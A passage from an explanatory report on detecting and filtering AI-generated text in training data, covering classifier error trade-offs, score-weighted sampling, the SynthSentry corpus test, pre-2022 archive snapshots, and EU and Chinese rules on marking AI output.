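The filter keeps 695 documents, of which 30 (about 4%) are synthetic, and removes 5% of the human text. If it correctly classifies only 86% of the human documents and 86% of the synthetic ones, roughly ModernBERT's average on unfamiliar text, then 6.5% of the documents it keeps are synthetic and it removes 14% of the human text.

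The result also depends on how much of the original text is synthetic. If only 1% of the documents are synthetic, the better classifier removes 9 of them and about 50 human ones, so roughly 85% of the documents it removes are human-written. Filtering such a collection probably does more harm than good.

### Weighting documents by a detector's score

Drayson and colleagues avoid a strict yes-or-no decision by drawing training passages at random, with a weight proportional to

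(1 − *q*)^*b*

where *q* is ModernBERT's estimate of the probability that a passage is synthetic, and a larger *b* makes the selection stricter. With *b* = 1, a passage with *q* = 0.1 is nine times as likely to be drawn as one with *q* = 0.9. With *b* = 2, it is 81 times as likely.

They tested this in the recursive loop with GPT-2 and SmolLM2, using equal amounts of human and synthetic text in each generation. The table shows how far weighting reduced the final perplexity compared with training on everything:

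| Model | How it chose words | Reduction in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | At random, using the model's own probabilities | 25.7% |
| GPT-2 | At random from the 50 most probable | 4.5% |
| SmolLM2 | At random, slightly favouring probable words | 1.5% |
| SmolLM2 | At random from the 50 most probable | 2.5% |

The benefit was large only for GPT-2 under purely random choice, which had also degraded badly in the earlier tests. The gains for the newer model were small.

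Weighting even beat a perfect filter that removed all the synthetic text. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen synthetic passages are useful. But their method drew 1.5 times as many passages as the pool contained, about three times as many as the perfect filter would have left. The extra training may explain part of the advantage. Both models are also small (117 million and 360 million parameters).

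Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues ignore tokens that the model already predicts with a probability above a cut-off, which requires no detector. In a simulation with a bell curve, a cut-off of 0.85 delayed the loss of variety, but 0.80 could make the spread grow without limit.

### SynthSentry

Myakala and colleagues introduced SynthSentry in September 2026 to test a whole corpus instead of single documents. A weak signal is easier to detect across many documents. Suppose synthetic documents score half a standard deviation lower than human ones on some measure, too little to classify any one of them. If 30% of 400 documents are synthetic, the average score falls by 0.15 standard deviations, three times its standard error of about 0.05.

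SynthSentry uses three measures:

| Measure | Expected change in synthetic text |
|---|---|
| Variety of words, relative to the length of the text | Falls |
| How steeply frequency drops from common phrases to rare ones | Becomes steeper |
| Disagreement among three small language models about how predictable the text is | Falls |

It combines them into one distance from a sample of clean reference text:

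*s* = √((*f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ))

*f* holds the corpus's three values, μ their averages in the reference text, and Σ their variances and correlations. If the measures are uncorrelated and a corpus is 2, 1 and 2 standard deviations from the averages, *s* = √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. If two measures are correlated, Σ prevents the formula from counting the same evidence twice. But *s* doesn't show whether the values are above or below average, so unusually varied human writing could also get a high score.

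**Ranking.** The researchers built 36 small corpora from clean sentences and repetitive templates, all of which they wrote themselves. The combined score had a correlation of 0.930 with the share of templates, but word variety alone did better, at 0.969. Templates are easy to detect because they repeat the same words, which fluent AI text does much less.

**New generators.** For each of four small language models, SynthSentry also had to separate 12 documents the model had written from 12 clean ones. It scored between 0.81 and 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing any scoring model related to the one that wrote the text changed the scores by −0.08 to +0.03, which is within the random variation between runs.

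**False alarms.** When the researchers set the threshold using the same 15 documents they had used to fit the score, up to 21% of clean documents were flagged instead of the intended 5%. Using 100 separate documents to set the threshold brought the rate to between 4.4% and 6.7% in all six domains, including law and medicine. But the "clean" text in every domain except source code was generated from templates, so the rates for real contracts and clinical notes could be quite different.

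Pruning the highest-scoring 60% of pieces from a collection that was 70% synthetic did not change how well a model learned eight planted facts. Pruning 75% deleted some of the documents that contained the facts, and recall fell from 100% to 75% in one run and from 87.5% to 62.5% in the other. The synthetic text had not harmed recall before pruning, so the test could show only the harm from removing too much.

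Running the three scoring models took 3,674 to 7,047 hours per billion tokens on one processor core, so a trillion tokens would take at least 400 years. Using the models only on borderline pieces cut the computing time by 62%. Graphics processors would reduce it much further, but the researchers had none to test.

Myakala and colleagues acknowledge that these tests are small and that none used text from a recursive loop. They also have yet to compare SynthSentry with the obvious alternative of running an ordinary detector on every document and averaging the results. Testing a whole corpus is sensible, but there is no good evidence yet that SynthSentry works on the web.

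### Snapshots from before late 2022

SynthSentry needs reference text that people almost certainly wrote. The simplest source is an archive copy made before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It requires no detector, and a hash shows that nobody has changed the copy since. The archive's capture date is better evidence than the date on the page, which a publisher can alter.

Snapshots can also help to measure a detector's false alarms, supply real data for every round of training, and provide a fixed test set.

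Old text contains some machine output, because machine translation and GPT-3 were already in use. It also goes out of date. A snapshot from 2021 contains no building code from 2025, so a developer who wants current facts has to add newer text and check where it came from. Some organisations have too little old text, and Myakala and colleagues expect this shortage with clinical and internal company documents.

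### Authorship and truth

Provenance can show who wrote a statement, but not whether it is true. People wrote the false claims in the bixonimania papers and GSM8K's wrong answer of 150 apples, so both would pass a perfect filter for AI text. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" would remain even in a snapshot of text from before chatbots, because it came from an earlier scanning error. The same filter would remove computer-checked proofs written by AI, as well as machine-written science questions for which a teacher who checked 240 found no wrong answers.

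Records still help people judge truth because they can show whether sources are independent or copied from one another, as some papers that cite a non-existent article were.

### Laws on marking AI output

In the European Union, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format. Systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that day, and older ones by 2 December 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set the later date. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

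Companies can use a voluntary code to comply, and Anthropic counts about 190 signatories. The code generally asks providers to combine several kinds of marking, according to Faegre Drinker's *Commission confirms transparency code of practice as adequate*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that one of the code's chairs expects watermarks to reduce quality only in very short texts, with the threshold set at 200 tokens.

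The Act also requires visible labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text about matters of public interest (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Publishers can omit the label from text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A crawler may therefore be unable to distinguish an AI-drafted news article from any other, unless the provider's watermark has survived the editing.

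For training data, the main gap in Article 50 is older text. Most AI writing published between late 2022 and August 2026 carries no mark, and the law does not require anyone to add one. It also doesn't require developers to look for marks in the data they collect.

The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025. The measures require visible labels on many kinds of AI content and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Online platforms must check uploads for the hidden label. If they find none but detect other signs of AI generation, they must label the content as suspected AI output.
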